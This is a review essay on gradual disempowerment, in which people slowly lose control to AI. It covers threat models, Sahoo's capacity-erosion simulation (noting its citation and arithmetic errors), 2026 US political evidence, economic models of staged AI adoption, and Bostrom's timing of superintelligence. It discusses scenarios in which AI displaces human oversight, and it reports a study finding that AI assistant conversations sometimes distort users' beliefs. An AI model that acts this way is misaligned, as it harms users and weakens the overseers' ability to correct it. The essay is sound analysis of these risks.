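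Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not be able to protect their economic position by voting, because influence between the economy, the state and culture can just as easily work against them. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one area can also make another area worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on a state that no longer relied on taxes from their work.

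*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of "token taxes" on AI, therefore argues that governments must pass such taxes before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Passing the taxes early would start the payments, but a later government that did not need its citizens could still cut them.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) also describes how disinformation, lower wages and concentrated wealth could reinforce each other and together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Bales claims only that a catastrophe of this kind is plausible enough to study, and deliberately leaves out the ways AI might help.

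### Disempowerment spirals

The essay *Disempowerment spirals* describes a more general pattern, in which a threat weakens the ability to respond to that same threat. A criminal gang that intimidates witnesses and bribes the police becomes harder to prosecute with each success. The essay divides the ability to respond into three capacities:

- Reasoning capacity is the ability to notice a problem and work out what would help.
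- Implementation capacity is the ability to carry out the response.
- Coordination capacity is the ability of a group to work together against the threat.

A minister who wants to limit inspection software needs analysts who can tell that it is missing contaminated food, inspectors who can take over, and enough agreement among ministries and parties to pay for them. Losing any one of these could block the response.

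A threat that damages the capacity to respond usually weakens responses to other threats too. HIV destroys the immune system, and patients then die of infections that a healthy body would survive. Similarly, a ministry that lost its inspectors to AI would be less prepared for a food scandal unrelated to AI.

The essay also argues that the point of no return normally comes well before the worst harm. For example, a company can still be trading after it has lost too many key employees to recover. People may therefore still have considerable power when they pass that point, but not enough to contain the problem.

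The essay's examples show that such spirals happen, but not how often. In many cases a growing threat provokes a stronger response, and the essay accepts that people may bring a spiral under control early. It also acknowledges that its link to existential risk is not a "tight argument".

### Sahoo's simulation

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) gives a timeline for such a spiral. Sahoo imagines governments after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In this scenario, AI systems that compete for attention push visible crises to the top of the agenda. Governments move staff from prevention to emergencies and hand more decisions to AI, and officials gradually lose the ability to question those decisions.

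In the model, capacity changes from one year to the next as follows:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ × (1 − δDₜ − α·1[Cₜ unused]).

Capacity, C, is the ability of human institutions to contest and change AI recommendations. Delegation, D, is the share of decisions that people leave to AI without deliberating themselves. The erosion rate, δ, is the fraction of capacity lost each year under full delegation. Institutions lose a further fraction, α, in years when they don't use their remaining capacity.

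In a second equation, Dₜ = f(Sₜ, 1/Cₜ), delegation rises with S, the pressure from attention-seeking systems, and rises further as capacity falls. Delegation and the loss of capacity therefore reinforce each other. Sahoo treats the loss as irreversible below a certain level of capacity, because rebuilding human expertise would compete for money with AI systems that already do the work.

The table shows Sahoo's three scenarios. The last two columns are calculated from the first equation for the extreme case in which governments delegate everything and never use their remaining capacity.

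| Scenario | δ | α | Sahoo's threshold | Years until a tenth of capacity is left | Implied q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.03 | 0.02 | 40–50 years | 45 | 0.80 |
| Baseline | 0.08 | 0.09 | 15–20 years | 12 | 0.52 |
| Fast | 0.15 | 0.15 | 8–12 years | 6 | 0.36 |

The implied q is based on the assumptions that evidence arrives after five years on average and that a late intervention prevents a share of the loss equal to the remaining capacity. In the earlier example of a threat with a 10% chance of being real, waiting was better if q was above 0.64. Only the slow scenario meets that condition, so whether waiting is better depends on the assumed decay rate.

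Those rates are assumptions, not measurements of any government, and the thresholds of 40–50, 15–20 and 8–12 years follow from them. Sahoo considers the result robust because every scenario has a threshold. But the capacity equation has no term for hiring, training or reform, so capacity can stay level or fall but never rise. Under this equation, continued delegation eventually exhausts capacity.

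The support for the rates is also weak. Sahoo cites research on outsourcing, privatization and people's reliance on AI. One source cited for a monthly loss of cognitive skills is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. Another, cited for what organizations lose when people change roles, is about superintelligence and corporate capitalism. Sahoo also compares the yearly erosion rate with a reported monthly loss of 10–15%, although even 10% a month compounds to 72% a year.

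Sahoo uses the US federal budget as a historical check. By the paper's classification, annual spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. Governments made little use of modern AI during most of that period, so the figures could at best show that emergencies crowd out prevention. Sahoo also puts prevention at about 86% of federal spending before the crisis, which is an error because $150 billion was only about a twentieth of the budget.

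Sahoo acknowledges that the rates are uncertain, that one country is too small a sample, and that real institutions can change abruptly. The paper is more useful as a precise statement of the worry than as a forecast.

### Signs of decline

The planned job cuts in the Netherlands and New Zealand would reduce implementation capacity if they went ahead and AI failed to replace the lost expertise. AI is only one of the reasons for the cuts.

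Loss of skill may be harder to see than job cuts. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes "capability masking", in which AI keeps an organization's output high while fewer of its people understand the work. Its main concern is junior posts. An inspectorate that stops hiring trainees in 2026 saves money immediately and still has its experienced staff, but in 2036 it has few people ready to replace them. Figures on current performance would not show this kind of decline for years.

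The largest body of data concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of distorting a user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

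In a separate set of conversations that users had given feedback on, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, though a change in who gave feedback could explain the increase. Users also rated these moderate or severe cases higher than the average conversation. Two of the four researchers also co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, which makes the modest size of the main result notable.

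They warn against treating every lost skill as lost power. Few sailors can still navigate by the stars, but satellite navigation has not made them less able to choose where to go. By this standard, it does not matter if food inspectors forget how to count bacteria by hand, as long as they can still tell when the software's count is wrong.

Industry influence could weaken coordination. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that super PACs (campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts) funded by the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent $250 million on the US elections of November 2026. But in the competitive races, most of that money backed losing candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans supported by AI super PACs lost.

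Groups on both sides of the AI debate put money into elections. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $27.9 million from AI-focused groups on the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want more safety or tighter limits. But companies can also gain influence outside elections, by lobbying officials or supplying expertise that a ministry lacks.

### Signs of growth

Voters are paying attention to AI. Gage reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, went against the industry. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Chow (2026) found in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres had helped shape important races.

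Two other accounts are more cautious. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more voters named other concerns, including corruption and the cost of living. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged that AI had decided few votes outside certain local contests. People can also oppose a data centre next to their town without having a view on whether software should replace food inspectors. The results show that people can organize against a visible effect of AI. This is some evidence that they can coordinate, but little evidence of whether they could do so against effects they cannot see.

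Congress has moved more slowly than public opinion. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described a Republican and a Democratic senator pressing for a vote on their own bill. But Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, considered the chance to act before the elections essentially gone.

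The prospects then improved. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December Congress had three serious bills before it, each of which would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Hashim expects a strong law early in 2027, though the president would still have to sign it.

Evaluation capacity has also grown. British and American government institutes were already testing leading models in 2024, and Bales draws on their results. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

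### Falling or only lagging?

Society's capacity to act can grow and still fall behind the need for it. Suppose a regulator has 100 evaluators for 10 powerful AI systems, and a few years later has 200 evaluators for 100 systems. Its staff has doubled, but the number of evaluators per system has dropped from ten to two.

Most of the evidence from Congress fits this pattern of lag. Legislators know more about AI and have stronger proposals than they did a year earlier, but companies keep releasing new systems while the bills are pending. By contrast, an inspectorate that loses its experts and stops training new ones has become less capable in absolute terms. So far, the US political system seems to be getting better at noticing AI problems and coordinating a response, while some civil services risk losing the ability to carry one out.

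A lag can affect q as much as a decline, because q depends on whether the intervention would work against the problem as it then stands. But the two call for different remedies. A government can close a lag by hiring faster or by slowing the technology's spread, while replacing lost expertise may take a decade.

AI itself complicates the comparison. An inspectorate with good software may catch more contaminated food than it ever did. This increases the inspectorate's general capacity, but it does not help a minister who needs to switch the software off.

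### Objections and replies

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People in them lose their influence with little resistance. Disruptive technology has repeatedly led to organized resistance, from the textile workers who broke machines in 1811 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better placed to organize. The European Union, China and the United States also differ so much in their institutions that they are unlikely to lose influence in the same way or at the same speed.

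The 2026 elections support Jedlička's point that resistance should be part of the model, but resistance may fail. Machine-breaking had little lasting effect, and Jedlička expects groups that profit from AI to organize too. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI surveillance could let a state stop protests before they become a threat, and that countries that limit AI may fall behind those that don't. Differences between countries help only if the more careful ones can withstand that competition.

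Tom Davidson, in the rough notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, challenges the economic step. Davidson argues that even if wages disappear, people will still own the companies and computers and receive the income from AI. Davidson accepts that this could leave a small group with extreme power, but thinks that for everyone to lose power would probably require misaligned AI, meaning systems that do not do what people want. Davidson guesses that the loss of all human power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

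Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is valuable only to the extent that the state is willing to protect it. This is already true today, but workers who lose their savings can earn more, which is not an option for someone who lives only on investments. Kulveit and colleagues also point to England's landed aristocracy, which was rich at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

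Another reply is that an institution's AI may serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge of it. British tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say over it. However, one English king was executed and another deposed in struggles over royal power, so the example also suggests that people at the top notice when they are losing control and fight back.

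Davidson's objection about timing bears most directly on q. Davidson argues that a sudden takeover might be impossible to stop by the time anyone sees it, but a gradual process gives people time to study it and respond better than they could today, with help from powerful AI. Davidson therefore suggests leaving much of the work until later. This is option theory's case for waiting, and it depends on a high q. Kulveit and colleagues reply that disempowerment may damage the usual means of correcting course and may cause harms that people fail to recognize.

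Each side is probably right about a different kind of harm. The vote against data centres suggests that people respond to harms they can see near their homes. If capability masking is common, they may not respond to a slow loss of expertise until they need that expertise.

### What would it take to estimate q?

The retention probability, q, applies to a particular intervention, so a whole society has no single q. For the minister, it might be the chance that human inspectors could take back all serious cases in five years. To estimate q, researchers would first have to specify the intervention, the delay and what counts as success.

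They could then split q into the chance that people notice the problem, the chance that they agree on the measure if they notice, and the chance that they can carry it out if they agree. If these are 90%, 80% and 70%, q is about 0.5. Perfect monitoring would raise it only to 0.56, while a guaranteed ability to carry out the measure would raise it to 0.72. A general index of human influence would not show this difference.

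Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, its share of major corporate decisions, the complexity of new laws, and AI's role in courts and security forces. These figures would show how much influence has moved to AI, but not whether people could take it back. Sahoo suggests measures closer to that ability, such as how long policy experts stay in their jobs, how well institutions coordinate without AI, and how often officials challenge AI's recommendations.

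The rate of challenges could fall because officials have stopped checking or because the software makes fewer mistakes. A ministry could distinguish these causes by adding known errors to the software's reports and counting how many the inspectors catch. To learn whether it could carry out the measure, it could record how many serious cases its staff can handle without the software and how long it takes to train a new inspector.

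Researchers would also need evidence on recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0 (no meaningful human agency) to 1 (strong human influence), but only as conceptual shorthand. The paper counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. A country at 0.4 that can still retrain its officials may therefore be safer than one at 0.6 that cannot. Cases in which governments took back outsourced or automated work would show how often such recoveries succeed and how long they take.

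The hardest problem is that tests of present institutions could overestimate q, because if the threat is real, AI companies will probably become richer and governments more dependent on them. The closest available evidence would come from comparing the agencies that have already delegated the most to AI with similar agencies that have delegated little, over several years.

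## What do economic models say about adopting AI slowly?

Researchers can compare agencies that delegate heavily to AI with agencies that delegate little only if some agencies hold back. Slow adoption can therefore produce evidence, but the agencies that hold back miss the benefits of delegating. Several economists have modelled this trade-off since 2023. Their advice differs mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover that a technology is harmful.

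### When danger becomes visible with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume passive learning. Their model economy has many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous. If it is, a "disaster" will come at an unknown date, when it turns out to have harmful uses across the economy. Every sector still using it then suffers damage. Most would want to switch back, but each has some chance of being unable to. A school system, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that they harmed its students.

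Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming. A sector should use the new technology once

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)].

The left side is this year's gain. Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. μ is the probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then arrive, and η is the probability of being unable to switch back. The bracket is the loss to a sector that cannot switch back, which goes without the old technology's output while the new one does damage δ that exceeds its own output α. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus a growth rate g gives the present value of a loss that grows every year.

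Suppose both technologies have a quality of 1, α is 1.5, the damage is 2, the discount rate is 5% and the old technology grows by 2% a year. The sector then gains 0.5 this year by adopting. If the new technology grows by 3% a year, a sector that gets stuck loses 1/0.03 + 0.5/0.02, or 58.3. The sector should therefore adopt only if μλη is below 0.5/58.3, about 0.0086. If a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of all sectors would be stuck, this means adopting only if the probability of danger is below 34%.

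If the new technology grows by 4% a year instead, the loss from being stuck rises to 83.3 and the limit on μλη falls to 0.006, so the probability of danger must be below 24%. Faster growth makes slower adoption optimal because this year's gain depends only on how good the technology is today, while the damage grows with its capabilities. Most of the benefits of rapid growth also lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of them.

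This result holds only if the damage is large. If the damage were 1.2 instead of 2, a stuck sector would still get some net output from the new technology, and faster growth would make that output more valuable. The limit on μλη would then rise with growth from about 0.027 to 0.035.

In the 2023 working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman calculated how long adoption should take. They started with a 20% chance of danger, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they were also interested in lesser harms. Damage ranged from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption took about 40 years if the new technology grew 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grew 1.8 points faster. In their model, the faster-growing technology should enter its first sector sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, because it soon outperforms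 the old one, but it then takes much longer to reach the sectors where it could do the most damage.

These dates are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. The general pattern, in which adoption starts slowly and speeds up as confidence grows, depends less on the exact numbers. The published version calls this pattern typical, whereas the working paper stated it without qualification.

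The adoption condition depends on society's current belief about the danger, not on what it expects to learn. Until a disaster strikes, sectors in the model can switch back whenever they like, so using AI this year removes no choice next year. Society waits because the risk is too high now and will probably fall, which is a good reason to wait even if quasi-option value is zero. The minister with the inspectorate can't switch back as freely, because inspectors leave while the software still seems to be working well. If adoption itself gradually removes the ability to switch back, the model leaves out a further reason to go slowly.

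Private firms use the same condition but count only the damage they will bear themselves. If a firm in the 3% example expects to bear 1.6 of the damage of 2, it will adopt at any μλη below 0.013 instead of 0.0086. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from disinformation that harms democracy, so one of the most dangerous uses could be among the first. A tax equal to the damage firms ignore would correct this, but it would have to differ between sectors, and a government rarely knows enough to set it. A uniform tax cannot change the order in which sectors adopt, but barring the most dangerous sectors from using AI until a set date can. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some such rule is better than no regulation.

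### When harm shows only through use

If a technology's harm appears only once people use it, they learn nothing about that harm by delaying adoption. Gans argues for faster adoption in that situation, and the argument is stronger if people can reverse the adoption.

Gans uses a two-period model. Full use of AI brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, causes damage d. The probability that AI is harmful is μ. The government chooses what share of full adoption to allow in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals that share, so the government can learn about the harm only by allowing some adoption.

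Let the benefit be 1, the damage 3 and the discount factor β 0.9. A government that will learn nothing should adopt AI if 1 − 3μ is positive, which means up to a harm probability of 0.33. A government that learns from use, and can withdraw AI if it proves harmful, expects

1 − 3μ + 0.9(1 − μ)

from full adoption. This is positive up to a probability of (1 + β)b/(d + βb), or about 0.49. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in that denominator, but its own payoff formula gives a plus.) Between 0.33 and 0.49, the government accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is worth keeping.

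If adoption is irreversible, the government is stuck with whatever share it allows. Full adoption is then best only if the probability of harm is at most b/[(1 + β)d − βb], or about 0.21. Above that, the government should allow partial adoption, with a best share of 59% at a probability of 0.30 and 46% at 0.35. Above about 0.375, it should allow none. (The draft's formula puts this limit at 0.42, where its own payoff is already negative.) If the government could not learn, it would adopt fully at 0.30 and not at all at 0.35, so the prospect of learning leads an optimistic government to adopt less and a pessimistic one to adopt more.

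Gans also considers passive learning, which he calls "lab learning". The table compares the best first-period decisions, assuming that passive learning would reveal the truth by the second period.

| How the government learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | Adopt fully up to 0.33 | Adopt fully up to 0.33 |
| Passive learning | Adopt fully up to 0.33 | Adopt fully up to 0.21, otherwise wait |
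| Learning by doing | Adopt fully up to 0.49 | Adopt fully up to 0.21, partly up to 0.375 |

For an irreversible technology, the government should hold back from full adoption at the same point whether evidence will come anyway or only from use. Beyond that point, it should wait in the first case and run a trial in the second.

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary for general readers from Economic Policy, goes further and concludes that there is no reason to delay adoption when people learn about AI's harms by using it. That is true only in the reversible case. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a newspaper-style article, Gans (2024) accepts that some effects of AI will probably be hard to reverse and recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage. This is much closer to the partial adoption in the table.

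Gans doubts laboratory tests because they can detect direct effects but miss the ways people adjust. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a test and still change how people behave once millions use it. But some testing falls between the laboratory and full release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a two-stage policy. A regulator first decides whether developers may release an algorithm immediately or must test it in a controlled trial, and after a trial it decides between release and withdrawal. They find that a tax on expected harm could not achieve the same result, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each one believes.

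### When companies know more than the regulator

In the models so far, companies and the government learn the same things at the same time. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a company that learns more than its regulator as it develops a technology. The company is also more willing than the regulator to take risks, because it bears only part of the harm. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn.

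Suppose each expansion of a technology gains society 1 if the technology is safe and loses it 3 if it is harmful, while the company expanding it gains 1 or loses 1. The company will expand if it is more than 50% sure that the technology is safe, but society would want the company to be more than 75% sure. If several years pass without an accident, the company's confidence might rise from 55% to 65%. That rise is reasonable, since a lack of accidents is some evidence of safety, but 65% is still too low to justify the risk to everyone else.

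Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism" and show that it is the worst case for a regulator that doesn't impose a firm limit. Each period without bad news makes the company just confident enough to expand further, so a harmful technology spreads as far as possible before the bad news arrives. Learning a little can then be worse than learning nothing, because a company that learned nothing would stop at the scale its initial beliefs justified.

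The proposed solution is an adjustable quantity limit. The company may expand as it likes up to the limit, without paying extra tax, but may not go beyond it. The regulator sets the limit at the point where it would stop expanding if it ran the technology itself with only the information it has, and adjusts the limit as that information changes.

The argument that this limit gives the best guarantee has two steps. First, no rule can guarantee society more than the regulator could achieve by choosing the scale itself, because the company may know nothing extra. Second, the limit always does at least that well. If the company expands to the limit, the result is what the regulator would have chosen. If it stops earlier, it must have learned something discouraging, and society, which is more cautious than the company, would also have wanted to stop if it had known the same thing.

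A tax lacks this guarantee. In the example, a tax of 0.5 on each expansion would make the company exactly as cautious as society. But if the next expansion could do three times as much damage, the company would go ahead when it was 88% sure that the technology was safe, while society would require 90%. Small gaps in caution can matter a great deal. In one of Koh and Sanguanmoo's examples, the regulator's risk aversion is 2 on a standard scale. The worst-case loss under a linear tax levels off as the technology expands if the company's risk aversion is 1.6, but grows without limit if it is 1.4.

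They also advise against subsidies below the limit, since a subsidy could keep a company going after it gets bad news. Their model of good practice is clinical trials, because a drug company tests a new drug on a few people and then on larger groups, and either the company or the regulator can stop the testing.

The theory supports a form of regulation but does not determine how strict it should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that planning for the worst case is often a poor guide to policy, but defend it here because the worst case is plausible and very harmful. A regulator that learns little will have little reason to raise its limit, even if the technology is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo contrast drugs, which regulators know how to test, with AI, where regulators may have to pay for evidence that development does not produce by itself.

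### Limiting the speed of adoption

Some harms take both use and time to appear. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing with passive learning in a model where expansion is irreversible. In this model, the regulator gets the best guarantee by capping how far a company may expand in each period and adjusting the cap as it learns.

Suppose a ministry has 100 inspection offices, and a loss of skill from using AI software becomes measurable only after at least 20 of them have used it for two years. If the ministry installs the software in all 100 offices immediately, it discovers the loss after two years, with every office affected. If it installs the software in 20 offices and then pauses, it discovers the loss just as soon, with only those 20 affected, but the other 80 go without the software's benefits for two years.

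Slower expansion may also give people time to make the technology safer or to write better rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds when harms become harder to fix at larger scales. They support speed limits but not necessarily early restrictions, and in hindsight they consider a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments premature.

Companies have their own reasons to adopt AI in stages. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) recommends running pilots early if a company will learn skills that remain useful with later AI models, but waiting to commit to systems that cannot incorporate future progress. It also warns against judging companies by how much AI they have installed, because a company with many pilots may be learning fast or may be unable to decide. Counting a government's AI projects can mislead for the same reason.

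*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models how developers time their releases. A developer can make a cheap "patch", such as a small update or a price change, which is easy to undo, or an expensive "pivot", such as a new base model, which is harder to undo. In the model, developers patch often and pivot rarely. They also do best to stop publishing test results for a short, announced period before a major change, because fresh results could leave them wavering between acting and waiting.

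A regulator would want the opposite, since news is most useful just before the step that is hardest to reverse. Buhai would allow quiet periods only if developers announced them in advance, kept them short and did not all go quiet at once. He also proposes certifying products that customers can safely roll back to an earlier version, based on tests such as how long the rollback takes and which other systems depend on the product.

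Buhai's measure of welfare covers developers and their customers but not harm to anyone else, so his model can't show that staged release is safe for society. He proposes tests of the model's predictions but does not run them. The rollback proposal is still useful for distinguishing between reversing a software release and reversing its effects. A ministry could restore last year's inspection software in an afternoon, but that would not restore the skills its inspectors had lost.

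### Which kind of learning fits gradual disempowerment?

Different parts of the problem call for different kinds of learning. If software misses contaminated food, people will probably discover the failure through use, because some will fall ill and investigators can trace the cause. A limited trial would expose many of these failures, and the ministry could correct them while it still had inspectors. Gans's case for learning by doing is therefore strong for this kind of harm.

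In Gans's model, full use of a harmful technology reveals the harm by the next period. The loss of inspectors' skills also comes from use, but it is harder to detect because it takes years and the software's good results may hide it. If full use revealed harm by the next period only 10% of the time, the highest probability of harm at which full adoption is still best would fall from 0.49 to about 0.34 if adoption is reversible, and rise from 0.21 to about 0.31 if it is not. Both are close to the threshold of 0.33 without learning.

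Harm that is hard to detect therefore weakens both the argument for adopting quickly in order to learn and the argument for waiting for evidence. The government has to decide mostly on what it believes today. If better monitoring raised the chance of detection to 50%, the two figures would be 0.40 and 0.26, and how the government expected to learn would matter again.

Acemoglu and Lensman's optimism also depends on people noticing the harm. In their numerical example, 40 years without a disaster lower the probability of danger from 20% to about 3%. If a disaster were just as likely to occur but people had only a one in ten chance of recognizing it, 40 years without a recognized disaster would lower the probability only to about 19%. A government that treated those years as proof of safety would speed up adoption without good reason. Its mistake would be worse than that of Koh and Sanguanmoo's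 weakly optimistic company, which at least interprets its evidence correctly.

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models AI assistance that weakens people's ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. In the model, users get the immediate benefits but give less weight than society to keeping that ability, so they adopt more AI than is best for everyone. This excess can grow if their choices push the population past a threshold where the ability collapses. Moderate use can still benefit both users and society, since some of the effort that AI saves was redundant. This is an ordinary argument about side effects, so it justifies some restraint even if we would learn nothing from further research. Its strength depends on how much ability people lose, which the model assumes.

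The wider loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is the hardest to learn about, because a trial changes too little. If ten of 100 inspection offices lose their experts in a trial, they can still borrow experts from the other 90, so a successful trial is weak evidence of what would happen if all 100 adopted the software. People might learn the answer only by adopting AI so widely that they could not reverse it.

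If some countries adopted AI later than others, they could learn from the early adopters, as France might by watching how Dutch inspectorates use it. This would work only if the countries were similar enough to compare and some were willing to wait. Even then, the countries that adopted AI first would suffer any harm it caused during the experiment.

Of these models, the speed limit fits gradual disempowerment best, because the harms of disempowerment seem to need both widespread AI use and time to appear. It suits an inspectorate, where a ministry can count offices or cases, better than a whole society, where nobody has a single measure of AI's influence. The model also assumes that the regulator can enforce its cap in every period. If officials lose that power once AI handles more than half of all inspections, for example, the cap has to stay below half even when the regulator's evidence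 would justify raising it.

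## What does acting too early cost?

A cap on how many inspection offices may use AI software causes losses every year it stays in force. If the software turns out to be harmless, all of those losses were unnecessary.

Acting too early can deprive people of benefits. If the software finds contaminated food that inspectors miss, and a ministry holds it back for five years, people will fall ill who would otherwise have stayed healthy. An early rule may also require the wrong thing and then stay in force. If the law requires an inspector to sign every report, inspectors may sign without reading and lose their skills anyway, while the ministry keeps paying them. A country that restrains its own companies may fall behind countries that do not. A false alarm can also make people less willing to act on the next warning.

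The q model included the resources wasted on a needless intervention, but not this loss of later willingness. In its main example, acting now was better if q, the chance of keeping the capacity to act, was below 0.64. Suppose a needless intervention also makes the society 30 percentage points less likely to respond to a second threat, and not responding has an expected loss of 10. This adds 3 to the loss from a needless intervention, raising it from 4 to 7, and the break-even q falls to 0.37. The society should then act now only if its chance of losing the capacity to act is above 63%, rather than 36%.

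### Bostrom's case for moving fast

The largest claim about forgone benefits concerns deaths that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might prevent. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch it. About 170,000 people die every day. Superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing, but it might also kill everyone. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

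Bostrom's calculation counts only the interests of people alive today (a person-affecting perspective). An impersonal perspective would also count the future generations who would never exist if humanity died out. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes a successful launch would lower everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of 1,400 years. An immediate launch would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be about 33%.

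The answer changes if safety research can lower the risk during a delay. Each year of delay gives the average person a 2.5% chance of dying before the benefits arrive. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, another year of delay lowers a 50% risk by five percentage points, so waiting is worthwhile. Once the risk has fallen to about 19%, another year lowers it by less than two points, which no longer makes up for the deaths in the meantime. The table shows some of Bostrom's results.

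| Initial risk of catastrophe | Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay, no discounting | Best delay, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years |
| 95% | 0% | None | Never launch |

Discounting matters so much because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. It makes success worth less today but barely reduces the weight given to the risk of dying soon. In other versions Bostrom tries, the delays are shorter if life after success is twice as good, and longer if each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before.

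Bostrom expects a pause to help most once AGI has been built, because researchers can learn more from a finished system than from its weaker predecessors. In one scenario, the risk falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for nearly four months and 25% for the following year, before progress slows again. A pause covering those 16 months would cut the risk by almost half, whereas the same delay before AGI would cut it by only 6 or 7%. Bostrom therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and pausing briefly before full deployment.

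In another version, developers run safety tests during the pause and launch only when the results are good enough. This raises expected utility by 0.06% to 3.6% compared with launching on a fixed date, depending on the scenario. Bostrom attributes these small gains partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive. In some scenarios, testing leads to an earlier launch.

The plan depends on someone still being able to pause when AGI arrives. If there were only a 30% chance of that, the late pause would cut the risk by about 14% on average. Three extra years of ordinary safety research before AGI would cut it by the same amount.

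### What the life-expectancy calculation leaves out

The case for haste depends heavily on how much weight people give to future generations. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader reran the model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch drops from about 19% to 6%, and the people who wait can still expect to live another 1,000 years.

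The strongest reaction was to how much risk the model sometimes allows. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom points out that an immediate launch can be the best choice under the model even at a 95% risk of catastrophe, a gamble he thinks most people would find absurd. He argues that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a gamble, and criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent.

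Other critics object to measuring people's interests in years of life. Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers behind the gradual disempowerment argument, wrote in the same discussion that people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. He said that, in terms of the surgery comparison, a planner decides to operate without asking what the patient wants.

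Bostrom replied that he sees the person-affecting perspective as one part of a more complicated view, worth examining separately. The 97% figure is the risk at which a launch stops raising life expectancy, and he does not call that risk acceptable. He added that concern for one's children favours a later launch, but concern for one's parents an earlier one. He also observed that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations.

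These replies are a better defense of the exercise than of its use as a guide to policy, and Bostrom says that it does not support any particular policy on its own. The model also does not account for gradual disempowerment. A launch either kills everyone or gives everyone a long life, so a world in which people live for 1,400 years with no say in how they are governed counts as a complete success.

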